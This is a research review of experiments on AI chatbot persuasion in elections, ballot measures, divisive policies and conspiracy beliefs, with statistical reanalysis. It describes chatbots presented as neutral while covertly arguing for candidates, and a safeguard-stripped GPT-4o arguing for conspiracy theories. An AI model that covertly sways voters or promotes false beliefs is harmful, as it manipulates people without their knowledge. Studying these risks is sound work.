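In the experiment on the 2024 US presidential race, 2,306 Americans rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, and a conversation about either policy or the candidates' personal qualities. Participants chose the policy or quality that mattered most to them from a list of 19, such as abortion rights or trustworthiness, and wrote why. The chatbot used this writing and could search the internet for facts. After three rounds of messages,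 participants rated their preference again.

Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral and revealed its real instructions only at the end. Partisans might be more guarded with a chatbot that openly worked for the opposing campaign, so the experiment may understate how much they would resist one.

The 2025 experiments in Canada and Poland had much the same design. In Canada, 1,530 people compared Liberal leader Mark Carney with Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, 2,118 people compared Rafał Trzaskowski, a centrist, with Karol Nawrocki, whom the main right-wing party backed. Every conversation was about policy. Some of the chatbots worked under restrictions, such as a ban on using facts and evidence, so the comparison with the American results uses only the unrestricted conversations (766 in Canada and 523 in Poland).

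The ballot measure experiment had 501 participants, who first rated their support for the measure from 0 to 100. Strong opponents (below 20) talked with either a chatbot that favoured the measure or a control chatbot. Strong supporters (above 80) talked with either a chatbot that opposed it or a control chatbot. Everyone else talked with a chatbot that either favoured or opposed it.

### Putting the results on one basis

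In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect in the US presidential race at about 2 to 3 points and the effect on the ballot measure in double digits. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show how much partisanship reduces persuasion.

In the three election studies, every participant talked with a persuasive chatbot, so Lin and colleagues compared those who heard the case for one candidate with those who heard the case for the other. In the US, the two groups differed by 2.9 points. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by half of that, or about 1.4 points.

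On the ballot measure, the chatbot in favour moved strong opponents 14.8 points compared with the control chatbot, and the chatbot against moved strong supporters 5.6 points. Among people without a strong view, the gap between the two persuasive chatbots was 22.7 points. The election results are also gaps between opposing chatbots, but they include people with strong views.

A rough figure for all 501 people requires an assumption about what would have happened if people with strong views had heard their own side. If they would not have moved at all, the gap for each group is simply the effect of the opposing chatbot, and the average, weighted by the number of people in each group, is:

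(99 × 14.8 + 193 × 22.7 + 209 × 5.6) / 501 ≈ 14 points

The four contests then compare as follows.

| Contest | People | Gap between opposing chatbots (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian election | 766 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish president | 523 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Psychedelics measure | 501 | about 14 | about 11 to 17 |

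Half of the American conversations were about personal qualities. Lin and colleagues' estimates imply a gap of about 3.8 points for conversations about policy and 2 points for those about personal qualities. The policy figure is the fairer one to compare with the Canadian and Polish results.

The US presidential race stands out even at 3.8 points, but this isn't true of partisan elections in general. Canadians and Poles were also choosing between candidates of rival parties, yet the gaps there were about 70% of the gap on psychedelics, and the difference could be due to chance.

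Among people who disagreed with the chatbot, the gap between the two topics also shrinks when both sides of the psychedelics measure are included. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her when the conversation was about policy. Strong opponents of legal psychedelics moved 14.8 points, about four times as far, but strong supporters, who also faced a chatbot they disagreed with, moved only 5.6. The average for the two groups is about 8.5 points, roughly twice the figure for Trump voters. The comparison is still uneven, since the 3.9 points is presumably a pre-post shift and covers only one direction.

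The ballot measure experiment also provides some evidence that participants weren't just being agreeable. The pro-psychedelics chatbot made strong opponents somewhat more favourable to legalizing drugs in general but barely changed their views on cannabis. If they had only wanted to please the chatbot, they would probably have raised every rating.

### Room to move

A divided electorate can produce a small gap between people who hear opposing chatbots, even if every argument works equally well. Suppose an argument moves people 5 points whenever they have room on the scale. People in the middle would end up 10 points apart. A Trump supporter already at 100 can move only when the chatbot argues for Harris, so the gap among such supporters would be 5 points.

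The experiment's other main question, how likely people were to vote, shows how much a scale's upper limit can affect measured persuasion. At least half of the American participants began at 100% and had no higher number to choose. Among Harris supporters who began lower, those who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot ended up 5.2 points more likely to vote than those who talked with the pro-Trump one. Among those who began at 100%, the gap was 0.5 points. For Trump supporters, the corresponding gaps in favour of the pro-Trump chatbot were 4.0 and 0.8 points. Because of the limit, the small gaps among people who began at 100% don't show that they ignored the chatbot.

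But a lack of room on the scale can at most halve the gap in candidate preference, and the American gap was well under half the Canadian one. It also does not explain why Trump voters moved so little towards Harris, since they had room to move across most of the scale.

Americans' preferences also seem to have been more settled. Lin and colleagues' model, which predicted people's final preference mainly from their initial one, accounted for 94% of the variation in the US, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. This fits the loyalty view, but Americans may instead have kept their preferences because they had already heard the arguments.

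### What else differed between the contests

Trump had already been president and Harris was vice president, so voters knew a lot about both. Carney and Nawrocki had never held elected office. If persuasion depends on telling people something new, as Broockman and Kalla argue, it should have been easier for chatbots to persuade voters in Canada and Poland, however partisan those elections were.

Lin and colleagues' results with restricted chatbots support this explanation. When the chatbots could not use facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. However, chatbots moved people about as far towards the better-known candidates as towards the newcomers. In Canada, the pre-post shift was 5.2 points towards Poilievre and 4.6 towards Carney. New facts about a newcomer could help either side, since a chatbot can argue for Poilievre by arguing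 against Carney.

Voters choose between two candidates in an election but decide on one policy in a ballot measure. Nai and Vargiu, who also refereed the article, questioned the scale for candidates in the published reviews, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. A rating of 50 could mean that someone likes both candidates, dislikes both or doesn't care. They also wondered whether making people set one candidate against the other had inflated the effects. If it had, the true effect in the presidential race would be even further below the effect on the ballot measure than the results suggest.

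In the Polish results, the measured effect depended on the question asked. Compared with the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot, the pro-Nawrocki one raised the share of people who said they would vote for Nawrocki by 6.3 points in the first round, which had many candidates. When the same people said how they would vote in a runoff between the two men, the difference was 13.3 points, though the conversations and the politics were the same. A twofold difference between two contests could therefore come from the wording of a question.

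The experiments also used different chatbots. Canadians talked with versions of GPT, DeepSeek or Llama, and Poles with GPT or DeepSeek, while the American experiment used a system of several AI agents. The audiences may also have differed in ways that have little to do with politics. In an exploratory analysis, trust in AI best predicted how much Canadians' views shifted, while age was the best predictor among Poles, with older people shifting less. If Americans trusted AI less than Canadians did, the same chatbot would persuade them less on any topic.

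### Policies within an election

Comparing policies within one election avoids many of these problems, because the candidates, country and chatbots stay the same. Lin and colleagues did this for Canada and Poland and found that the gap between opposing chatbots varied with the policy people discussed.

Chance alone would make the gap vary a good deal between policies, though. The researchers reported a policy separately if at least 30 people had discussed it. In Canada, final ratings varied by about 18 points around the predicted value, so the standard error of the gap for a group of 30 is 2 × 18 / √30, or about 6.6 points. Even if the true gap were 10 points on every policy, some policies could easily show a gap near zero and others a gap above 20.

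Participants also chose the policy themselves, so a difference between healthcare and immigration might reflect a difference between the people who care most about each. Another referee pointed out that people may hold especially firm views on their top issue, and that such issues are often closely tied to a party. The referee asked the researchers to discuss assigning policies at random instead, which would separate the effect of the policy from the effect of who chose it.

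### Experiments on divisive policies

Other researchers have had AI argue about divisive policies rather than candidates. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in May 2024, one about immigration (1,862 participants) and one about teachers bringing their political views into the classroom (1,819 participants). GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view, in either a single message or a six-turn conversation, while control groups read or chatted about board games.

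Most of the persuasion effects were between 2.5 and 4 points, and conversations were no more persuasive than single messages. Argyle and colleagues had expected liberals to be less flexible on immigration and conservatives to feel more strongly about schools. As expected, GPT-4 moved liberals further towards the conservative position on schools than on immigration. But the two issues were tested in separate experiments, with fewer than 90 liberals in each condition. The researchers say they cannot tell whether liberals held firmer views on immigration or GPT-4 had better arguments about schools.

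*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct comparison of topics. All 4,955 participants gave their views on vaccine mandates, rigged elections and the deportation of immigrants, and everyone outside the control group first read a message on each topic. Because the same people answered on all three topics, differences between topics could not come from differences between participants. Political consultants or GPT-4 wrote the messages, and GPT-4 sometimes wrote in the style of a Democrat or a Republican without naming a party.

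If party loyalty makes people resist, an argument in the language of their own party should persuade them more. Across the three topics, the average gain was less than 2 points, which could be due to chance. The gain was about 4 points in two of the six cases, for messages arguing that elections are rigged and messages arguing against vaccine mandates. But the test was weak, because readers correctly identified which party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time.

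The researchers chose all three topics because they were polarized. They suggest that persuasive effects could be larger on less polarized topics, but they did not test any.

### Two issues, two directions

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the largest of these studies, Chen, Kalla and Le randomly assigned 19,145 people to one of two issues: whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15, or whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. The study reports the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so an effect of 20 points means that 20 more people in every 100 did so.

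In the first experiment, the chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 points and opposition to the higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. Human campaign videos showed a similar difference, with effects of 13.5 and 5.9 points, although the 5.9 is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study. The same factor therefore seems to have made the minimum wage case harder for both the chatbots and the videos. That factor could be the issue or the political side, since this experiment changed both together.

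The second experiment covered both sides of each issue, and the chatbots always argued against the person's existing view. Averaged over the four AI models, the effect was about 16 points on immigration and 14 on the minimum wage. The direction of the argument mattered much more than the issue, with the chatbots winning over about 21 people in 100 when they argued for a policy and about 10 in 100 when they argued against it.

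Most of that difference seems to come from immigration. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on immigration, averaged across the two directions, was 19.3 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The standard error of an average of two widely differing estimates is about half the gap between them, so Claude must have won over roughly 31 people in 100 when it argued for the lower fees and 7 in 100 when it argued against them. On the minimum wage, the standard error was only 1.4, so the two directions had much more similar effects.

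A single figure for how far AI moves people on immigration would hide the difference between opponents and supporters of the lower fees. The researchers cannot say what caused this difference, because the two groups are made up of different people. Opponents may have held their views less firmly, or the case for the lower fees may have been easier to make than the case against them.

### Feelings about transgender people

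*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from November 2024, when the US election had made transgender rights prominent. The researchers randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to a short conversation with GPT-4o or to no conversation. The chatbot adapted its arguments to each person's moral values, for example by emphasizing fairness when talking with people who cared most about it.

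People who had the conversation rated their feelings towards transgender people about 4 points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. A week later the estimate was 1.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. About 12% of the conversation group dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If most of those who left disliked the chatbot's message, the 4-point estimate would be too high, although it held up when the researchers adjusted for the dropouts.

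Vargiu and Nai report that roughly a third of the effect in the US presidential race remained after a month. That is only slightly less than the share that remained for GPT-4o in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments on ordinary policies. The presidential effect was small but seems to have lasted almost as well, so fading doesn't by itself show that partisan attitudes revert.

Set side by side, these four studies share a gap.

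| Study | Divisive topics | Compares topics within one experiment? | Less divisive topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | 2 | No, one experiment for each | None |
| Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 | Yes, each person rated all three | None |
| Chen, Kalla and Le | 2 | Yes, with random assignment | None |
| Crabtree and colleagues | 1 | No | None |

All four studies show that AI can persuade people on divisive policies, but none can show whether it would have persuaded them more on a less divisive one. Comparing their results with those of other studies doesn't help much, because studies of the same divisive subject can produce very different results. On immigration, Argyle and colleagues found effects of a few points on an attitude scale, while Chen, Kalla and Le's chatbots won a fifth of people over to the position they argued for. The later study used newer models and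 asked about one specific policy instead of averaging three questions.

### The size of the penalty

The evidence that AI persuades less on polarized contests is fairly strong for the US presidential race. The gap between opposing chatbots was about a quarter of the gap on psychedelics when the conversation was about policy, and opponents moved about half as far. Some of that reduction is probably because voters knew the candidates well and many had little room to move. In Canada and Poland, the reduction was about 30%, but the true figure could be close to zero.

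The evidence that AI persuades less on partisan policies is much weaker. The minimum wage and benefits for illegal immigrants divide Democrats and Republicans, yet in Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment the chatbots won over 14 to 20 people in 100 on these issues. In the presidential experiment, the share who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by only 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points after the conversation. Newer models, longer conversations and different questions probably account for part of that difference. But if party division were the main obstacle, it should have held back the chatbots on these policies too. The results fit better with the idea that a choice between two famous candidates is unusually hard to change.

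Testing whether AI persuades less on partisan policy issues would take an experiment that randomly assigns people to many issues, some partisan and some not. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used a broadly similar design. It randomly assigned people in the UK to one of eight issues with real petitions, and in its second experiment four of the eight were highly salient. The same design could compare four partisan issues with four others. If true effects varied between issues with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of at least 2.1 points (3 × √(1/4 + 1/4)), however many people took part. The experiment could easily miss a 3-point difference. With 50 issues in each group, that minimum would fall to 0.6 points, small enough to detect a 3-point difference.

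## Whether people with firmer views move less

In *The Fairest Test*, an essay about his own research, the political scientist Yamil Velez points out that a fixed topic always produces a mixture of people who care deeply and people who "could not care less". In an experiment where everyone discusses immigration with a chatbot, for example, some participants have cared about it for decades and others have hardly thought about it. Velez sees this as a problem for any test of whether people defend their views. If firm views resist persuasion, researchers should be able to see it by comparing those people with each other.

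It is hard to isolate the effect of firmer views because people who hold them often also differ from others in their position on the scale, their knowledge, and how consistently they answer survey questions. Some of these differences make people move further, and some make them move less.

### Certainty and distance

Bayes' rule shows how far people would move if they weighed an argument fairly against everything they already thought. Picture someone's view of a policy as a bell curve on a scale from 0 to 100. The middle of the curve, called the prior mean, is the rating they would give. The variance of the curve, v, is large if they are unsure and small if they are confident. The chatbot's argument is evidence for some other rating, and it has its own variance, s, which is large if the argument is weak. The person then moves by:

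shift = v / (v + s) × (evidence − prior mean)

The fraction is the weight the person gives the argument, and the part in brackets is the distance between the argument and their current view. Suppose the argument points to a rating of 80 and s is 300.

| Person | Rating before | v | Weight on the argument | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure opponent | 20 | 100 | 25% | 15 |
| Sure opponent | 20 | 33 | 10% | 6 |
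| Unsure person in the middle | 50 | 100 | 25% | 7.5 |

The two opponents differ only in certainty, and the surer one moves less than half as far. The two unsure people differ only in where they start, and the one with the more extreme view moves twice as far because that person starts further from the position being argued for.

This makes extremity a poor measure of attitude strength. If the opponent at 20 had a variance of 43, they would move 7.5 points, the same distance as the unsure person in the middle. A researcher who sorted these two people by extremity would find no difference and might conclude that firmness doesn't matter. Distance may also partly explain why people who initially disagreed moved further than average in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

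A small shift isn't enough to tell why someone resisted. An unsure opponent who thinks the chatbot is biased might treat its argument as much weaker evidence, with s at 900 instead of 300. That person would move 6 points, the same as the sure opponent who trusted it.

### Where the scale ends

A ceiling effect, the lack of room near the end of a scale, matters most for people with firm views if they tend to choose the highest or lowest answer. It limits how far their answers can move only when the chatbot argues for their own side. If the chatbot argues against their side, a supporter at 98 on a 0–100 scale can move 98 points, while someone at 55 can move only 55.

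The end of a scale can even hide movement away from it. Two people may both choose 100 when asked how certain they are, although one is far surer than the other. If an argument makes the surer person slightly less certain, they may still choose 100, because their original certainty was higher than the scale could record. Their attitude will then look completely resistant even though it weakened.

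### Change that would have happened anyway

Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the average when people answer again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If ratings are equally spread out both times and have a correlation of r, the expected second rating is:

average + r × (first rating − average)

Suppose the average answer is 50 and the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.8. Without any persuasion, people who first answered 10 will average 18 the second time, and people who first answered 40 will average 42. If a chatbot adds 5 points to both groups, the pre-post shifts are 13 and 7 points, so the extreme opponents seem almost twice as easy to persuade.

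Researchers can correct for this drift by comparing treated participants with control participants who gave the same first answer. Control participants who first answered 10 also drift up by 8 points, and subtracting this from the treated participants' 13-point rise leaves the true effect of 5. Comparing the extreme opponents with the whole control group would not work, because the whole group's average doesn't drift.

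The same problem affects comparisons between people with weak and strong attitudes. People with weak attitudes give less stable answers, so the correlation between their first and second answers (r) is lower. If r were 0.6, those who first answered 10 would move up by an average of 16 points without hearing any argument. A study without a control group would therefore make people with weak attitudes look far more persuadable than people with strong ones.

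Even with a control group, people who are sure of their views may differ in other ways from people who are unsure. If the surest participants are also the oldest or the best informed, their age or knowledge could explain why they move less.

### Topics on which opinions run strong

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, avoided that last problem by randomly assigning topics instead of comparing people. They had 60 Americans rate a pool of debate questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, then chose 30 and sorted them by average opinion strength into three groups of ten (low, medium and high).

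Then 900 other participants each debated a random topic online for about ten minutes. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal details about the person they were debating, such as age and political affiliation. Participants argued for a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

GPT-4 with personal details did best. It raised the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81%, compared with a human opponent who had no such details. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) This advantage was clear on topics of low and medium strength. On high-strength topics it was 64%, with a 95% confidence interval from −15% to 216%, so it could be due to chance. GPT-4 without personal details, and humans with them,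 did not clearly differ from humans without them on any group of topics.

The three groups of topics don't reliably differ, so these results don't establish that strong opinions protect people. The overall figure of 81% lies well inside the interval for high-strength topics. If it is roughly the average of the three groups, the advantage on the other two averaged about 90%, and chance could easily produce the gap between that and the 64% on high-strength topics. Each group contains only a third of the debates, so the difference between two groups has a standard error about 2.4 times that of the overall effect. An experiment can therefore be large enough to detect GPT-4's overall advantage but much too small to show on which topics it shrinks.

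The design also provides little evidence about whether individuals with firmer views move less. Salvi and colleagues measured GPT-4's lead over human opponents, and that lead might not change if strong opinions made both equally less persuasive. They based each topic's strength on other people's average ratings, so someone debating a "high-strength" topic may not have cared about it. In most conditions, participants moved towards the side they had been told to argue, perhaps because they had spent ten minutes arguing for it.

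### The issue each person cares about most

In five experiments by Velez and Liu (2024), reported in *Confronting Core Issues*, Americans each wrote a sentence naming an issue they cared deeply about and their position on it. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, turned the sentence into a statement that the person could rate and wrote arguments about it. The later experiments used an improved version, often called GPT-3.5. In the first three experiments, participants named 66 issues, and even the most common, abortion, accounted for less than a quarter of the answers.

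The first experiment had usable data from 1,782 participants. Each read four short arguments that supported their position, four that opposed it, or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts. The researchers told some participants to judge whether the arguments were true and others to focus on what the arguments meant to them given their existing beliefs. The second instruction should make it easier for people to defend their views.

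Participants dismissed the arguments in 25% of their comments when all four opposed their position, compared with about 9% when all four supported it. But agreement with their own position hardly changed in any group. Because 71% of participants had already rated their certainty at 100, and the average rating was 97, the experiment could hardly have detected anyone becoming more certain.

The second experiment added a weaker attitude for comparison. Each participant also chose one issue, from a list of ten, that they followed but had no strong opinion on. They read the arguments a week after giving their first ratings, so they were less likely to repeat an answer just to seem consistent. The two kinds of issue differed as expected.

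| | Core issue | Peripheral issue |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with own position (1–7) | 6.76 | 5.03 |
| Average certainty (0–100) | 96 | 65 |
| Had held the view for more than four years | 76% | 41% |
| Gave the same agreement rating in both surveys | 81% | 44% |

On the peripheral issue, 16% of people said they had formed their view during the survey.

The next table shows how much less certain people were, on a scale from 1 to 9, when they read opposing or mixed arguments instead of only supportive ones.

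| Instruction | Arguments | Core issue | Peripheral issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the truth | All opposing | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Judge the truth | Mixed | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Think of your own beliefs | All opposing | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Think of your own beliefs | Mixed | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The standard errors are about 0.07 for core issues and 0.15 for peripheral ones. Averaged over the four rows, certainty fell about twice as far on peripheral issues as on core ones, which supports the idea that firmer views move less. But nearly all of the difference comes from people told to judge the truth. Agreement followed a similar pattern. It did not clearly change on core issues, but it fell 0.38 points on the seven-point scale among those who judged a mixture of arguments about a peripheral issue.

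The certainty scale may account for part of this. In the second experiment, 45% of people gave the highest possible answer to every certainty question about their core view, so some of them could have become less sure without it showing. Participants also judged arguments against their core view more harshly than arguments against a peripheral one, and dismissed them more often. So Taber and Lodge were right that people work hardest to defend their strongest attitudes, but in these two experiments the effort didn't make those attitudes stronger.

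In their third experiment, Velez and Liu used a longer argument and a proper control group. About 2,000 people read either a paragraph in which GPT-3.5 passionately disagreed with their core position or a news-like text on another subject. Those who read the rebuttal agreed with their own position 0.51 points less than the control group, equivalent to 8.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is a considerable effect for one paragraph about an issue each person had chosen as deeply important. Their certainty did not change. The most politically knowledgeable third moved further than the least knowledgeable third, although theories of motivated reasoning predict the opposite. That difference was barely statistically significant.

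Velez and Liu recruited these participants through a different survey company, and fewer of them (31%) started at the top of the certainty scale. The longer argument and the extra room on the scale may both help explain why this experiment found a clear change in agreement when the first two did not.

### Civil and hostile arguments

The earlier rebuttals had been polite, and Velez and Liu suspected that people might harden their views only when attacked. For the fourth experiment, they told GPT-3.5 to write an emotionally charged paragraph that directly attacked what the person had said. A supporter of free college, for example, read that "it is absolutely absurd to suggest that public universities should be tuition free".

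They also replaced the old scales with two that left more room at the top. One measured how willing people were to defend their position in situations such as a public interview, and the other how willing they were to make sacrifices for it. Only 13% of participants reached the top of the first scale, and fewer than 1% reached the top of the second. The fifth experiment used the same scales but compared hostile and civil arguments directly. Each of these experiments had about 2,000 participants, including a control group that read an unrelated text.

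| Experiment and argument | Effect on willingness to defend the view | Effect on willingness to bear costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, hostile | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Fifth, hostile | −0.02 (could be chance) | +0.20 |
| Fifth, civil | −0.22 | +0.09 (could be chance) |

Velez and Liu conclude that arguing against a firmly held view can strengthen it, but only if the argument is hostile. The evidence is decent but not uniform, with three of the four estimates for hostile arguments clearly positive and the fourth close to zero. Civil arguments made people less willing to defend their view, but no less willing to make sacrifices for it.

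Both scales also measure what people would do for their position rather than how much they agree with it. Someone who has just been insulted may want to stand up for free college without being any more convinced that it is a good policy. The experiments therefore don't show that hostile arguments would raise ratings on the policy scales that most AI persuasion studies use. Arguments from a polite chatbot should rarely backfire, even on the issues people care about most, but they may still persuade people less on those issues than on ones they care little about.

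### People who believe in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a hard case because many psychologists have argued that belief in them satisfies emotional needs and so survives any amount of evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change these beliefs had used evidence that was too weak or too general. In their two experiments, participants rated how strongly they believed a particular conspiracy theory, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. It either argued against that theory with evidence tailored to the participant or discussed an unrelated topic.

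Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. It also occurred among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and people became less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories that the AI had not mentioned. The comparison with an unrelated conversation matters because a study of believers selects people with high ratings, which would tend to fall even without persuasion.

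The journal Science later published a warning about the study. The researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and the public dataset contained errors. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. Among the 2,044 believers with complete ratings, the reduction is still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

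The result shows that committed believers can be persuaded, but commitment may still make a difference. A 20% reduction would take one person from 100 to 80, a drop of 20 points, and another from 60 to 48, a drop of 12. Under the Bayesian formula, both would be giving the same weight to evidence that points to zero. Committed believers could therefore give the evidence less weight and still move as many points as everyone else, because they start further from zero.

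In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election. An AI checked the specific claim each person made and argued against it. Confidence in the claim fell compared with a control conversation, and it fell most among the strongest deniers. However, their ratings also had the most room to fall, and regression to the mean would lower them most even if nobody argued with them. Separating persuasion from regression to the mean requires a comparison with equally strong deniers in the control group.

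### People who were unsure

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four later experiments in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. The AI then argued either for it or against it. Choosing uncertain people made the two directions of persuasion comparable, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways.

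In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. Belief in the theory initially averaged 55 out of 100. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The average effects were about the same size, but large shifts were more common when the AI argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

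All of these figures compare people's ratings before and after the conversation. The researchers left out a control group because people in their earlier studies had hardly changed their ratings after an unrelated conversation. Any drift that would have happened without persuasion would alter both figures, but not the 25.7-point difference between the two groups.

A fall of 12.1 points from 55 is a reduction of 22%, almost the same percentage as among the committed believers in 2024. This is surprising if firm beliefs resist evidence, and even more so if people treat their ratings as probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence changes the odds that a theory is true by the same factor, whatever the starting belief. Going from 55% to 43% divides those odds by about 1.6. The same evidence would take a believer from 80% to only 71%, but a 20% reduction would take them to 64%.

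The comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI models and participants. People may also choose 80 or 90 without being nearly that sure. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that an AI can influence only people who haven't made up their minds.

How far people moved depended heavily on the quality of the AI's case. When the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points instead of about 12. This was partly because GPT-4o did not argue for the theory at all in some conversations, but its case was also weaker when it did. Its arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before.

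Unsure people also differed a good deal in how far they moved. The researchers pooled all four experiments and estimated, for different kinds of people, the gap between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it. The gap was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter and 39.1 for the most movable. People who trusted AI more moved further, and frequent users of AI moved less. Political identity made no clear difference. The gap varied about as much between theories as between people. It was 38.7 points for the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 points for a supposed cover-up at Area 51, a secretive US military base. If a study compared firm and unsure people on different theories, researchers could easily mistake a difference between the theories for an effect of firmness.

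### The belief behind the attitude

Some firm attitudes may survive an argument because it addresses a belief that has little effect on them. Someone might oppose nuclear power mainly because they think nobody can store the waste safely, although they also think the plants cost too much. Suppose an argument that shifts their belief about waste by 20 points moves their attitude by 10, while an argument that shifts their belief about cost by 20 points moves it by only 2. A researcher who tested only the cost argument would think the attitude was almost immovable.

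Velez, Liu and Scott Clifford tested this idea in *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), since accepted by a leading political science journal. Participants told a language model about an issue position they held deeply and the belief they considered central to it, called the focal belief. The model then generated a factual argument against either that belief or a distal belief, which was relevant to the issue but which the participant had not mentioned. A third group received a placebo.

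In two large online samples, both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, and the change was still visible a week later. But arguments against focal beliefs changed people's attitudes more, and for longer. The researchers assigned the target at random, so the difference can't be due to people with focal beliefs being easier to persuade.

This may explain why fact-checks often correct a belief without changing the attitude it seems to support. It also suggests that experiments with one fixed message can exaggerate how firm people's attitudes are, because the message addresses only some participants' main concern. A chatbot that first asks people for their reasons can address those reasons, so its advantage over a leaflet may be greatest among people who have thought hard about an issue.

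### Why strong deniers moved most and core issues moved least

Hopkins and colleagues found that the strongest election deniers moved furthest, but Velez and Liu's second experiment found less movement on people's core issues than on peripheral ones. Differences in measurement probably explain much of this conflict. Hopkins and colleagues sorted people by how strongly they believed a false claim, so the firmest believers were also the furthest from the evidence. On Velez and Liu's core issues, nearly everyone started at the end of the scale, so the scale may not have captured some of the change.

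The extremity of people's views is not enough to predict who will move. In the ballot measure experiment by Lin and colleagues, strong opponents of legal psychedelics moved more than twice as far as strong supporters, although both groups started within 20 points of their end of the scale. The supporters may have been surer of their view, or the chatbot may have had a weaker case against the measure.

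The message can also change the result, even when measurement and attitude strength are the same. Civil and hostile arguments had different effects on people's willingness to defend their views within a single experiment that asked everyone the same questions. The same was true of arguments against focal and distal beliefs. Participants' attitudes were equally firm in both comparisons.

It is uncertain whether people who are more certain of their views move less when they start from the same position and hear an equally good argument. The comparison between core and peripheral issues gives some reason to think so, but people started much further from the middle on their core issues, and they heard different arguments on the two kinds of issue. A cleaner test would measure certainty separately from position and compare sure and unsure people who gave the same first rating, with a control group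 for each.

Such a test needs many participants. Suppose a study includes 1,000 people who are sure of their views and 1,000 who are unsure, and half of each group has a persuasive conversation. If ratings vary by about 19 points around the predicted value, as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, the difference between the two groups' persuasion effects would have a standard error of 1.7 points. The experiment would probably detect a difference if certainty reduced the effect from 10 points to 5, but it would usually miss a reduction from 10 points to 8.

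## Whether effects on an assigned topic carry over to ordinary chatbot use

In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland asked why experiments found so much more persuasion than surveys did. In many of the experiments he reviewed, a third to a half of the audience changed their opinions. In surveys, the mass media seemed to change few people's minds, about 5% in one study of a US election campaign.

Hovland thought experiments and surveys could both be right, partly because they studied different issues. Experimenters deliberately looked for issues on which opinions would change, since a small experiment might otherwise find nothing, while survey researchers usually asked about long-standing views that mattered to people. He also pointed to exposure. An experimenter can show a message to every participant, but outside experiments people choose what to read and hear, and often choose what they already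 agree with.

With chatbots the two reasons are connected, because the topic affects how often a persuasive conversation happens as well as how far it moves people. Participants in an experiment discuss scooter licensing because a researcher asked them to. At home they may never mention it to a chatbot. Roughly, as in Zaller's model of receiving and accepting a message:

average effect on all users = share who have the conversation × average effect on those who have it

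Suppose a chatbot moves people 12 points on scooter licensing and 4 points on taxes in an experiment. If one in 1,000 users discusses scooter licensing with it and one in five discusses taxes, the average effect across all users is 0.012 points for scooter licensing and 0.8 points for taxes. Scooter licensing would produce far less persuasion in practice, even though its effect in the experiment was three times as large.

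In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people. Without that cost, AI's advantage would be much larger, because text from a chatbot costs almost nothing.

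### Eight weeks of covert argument

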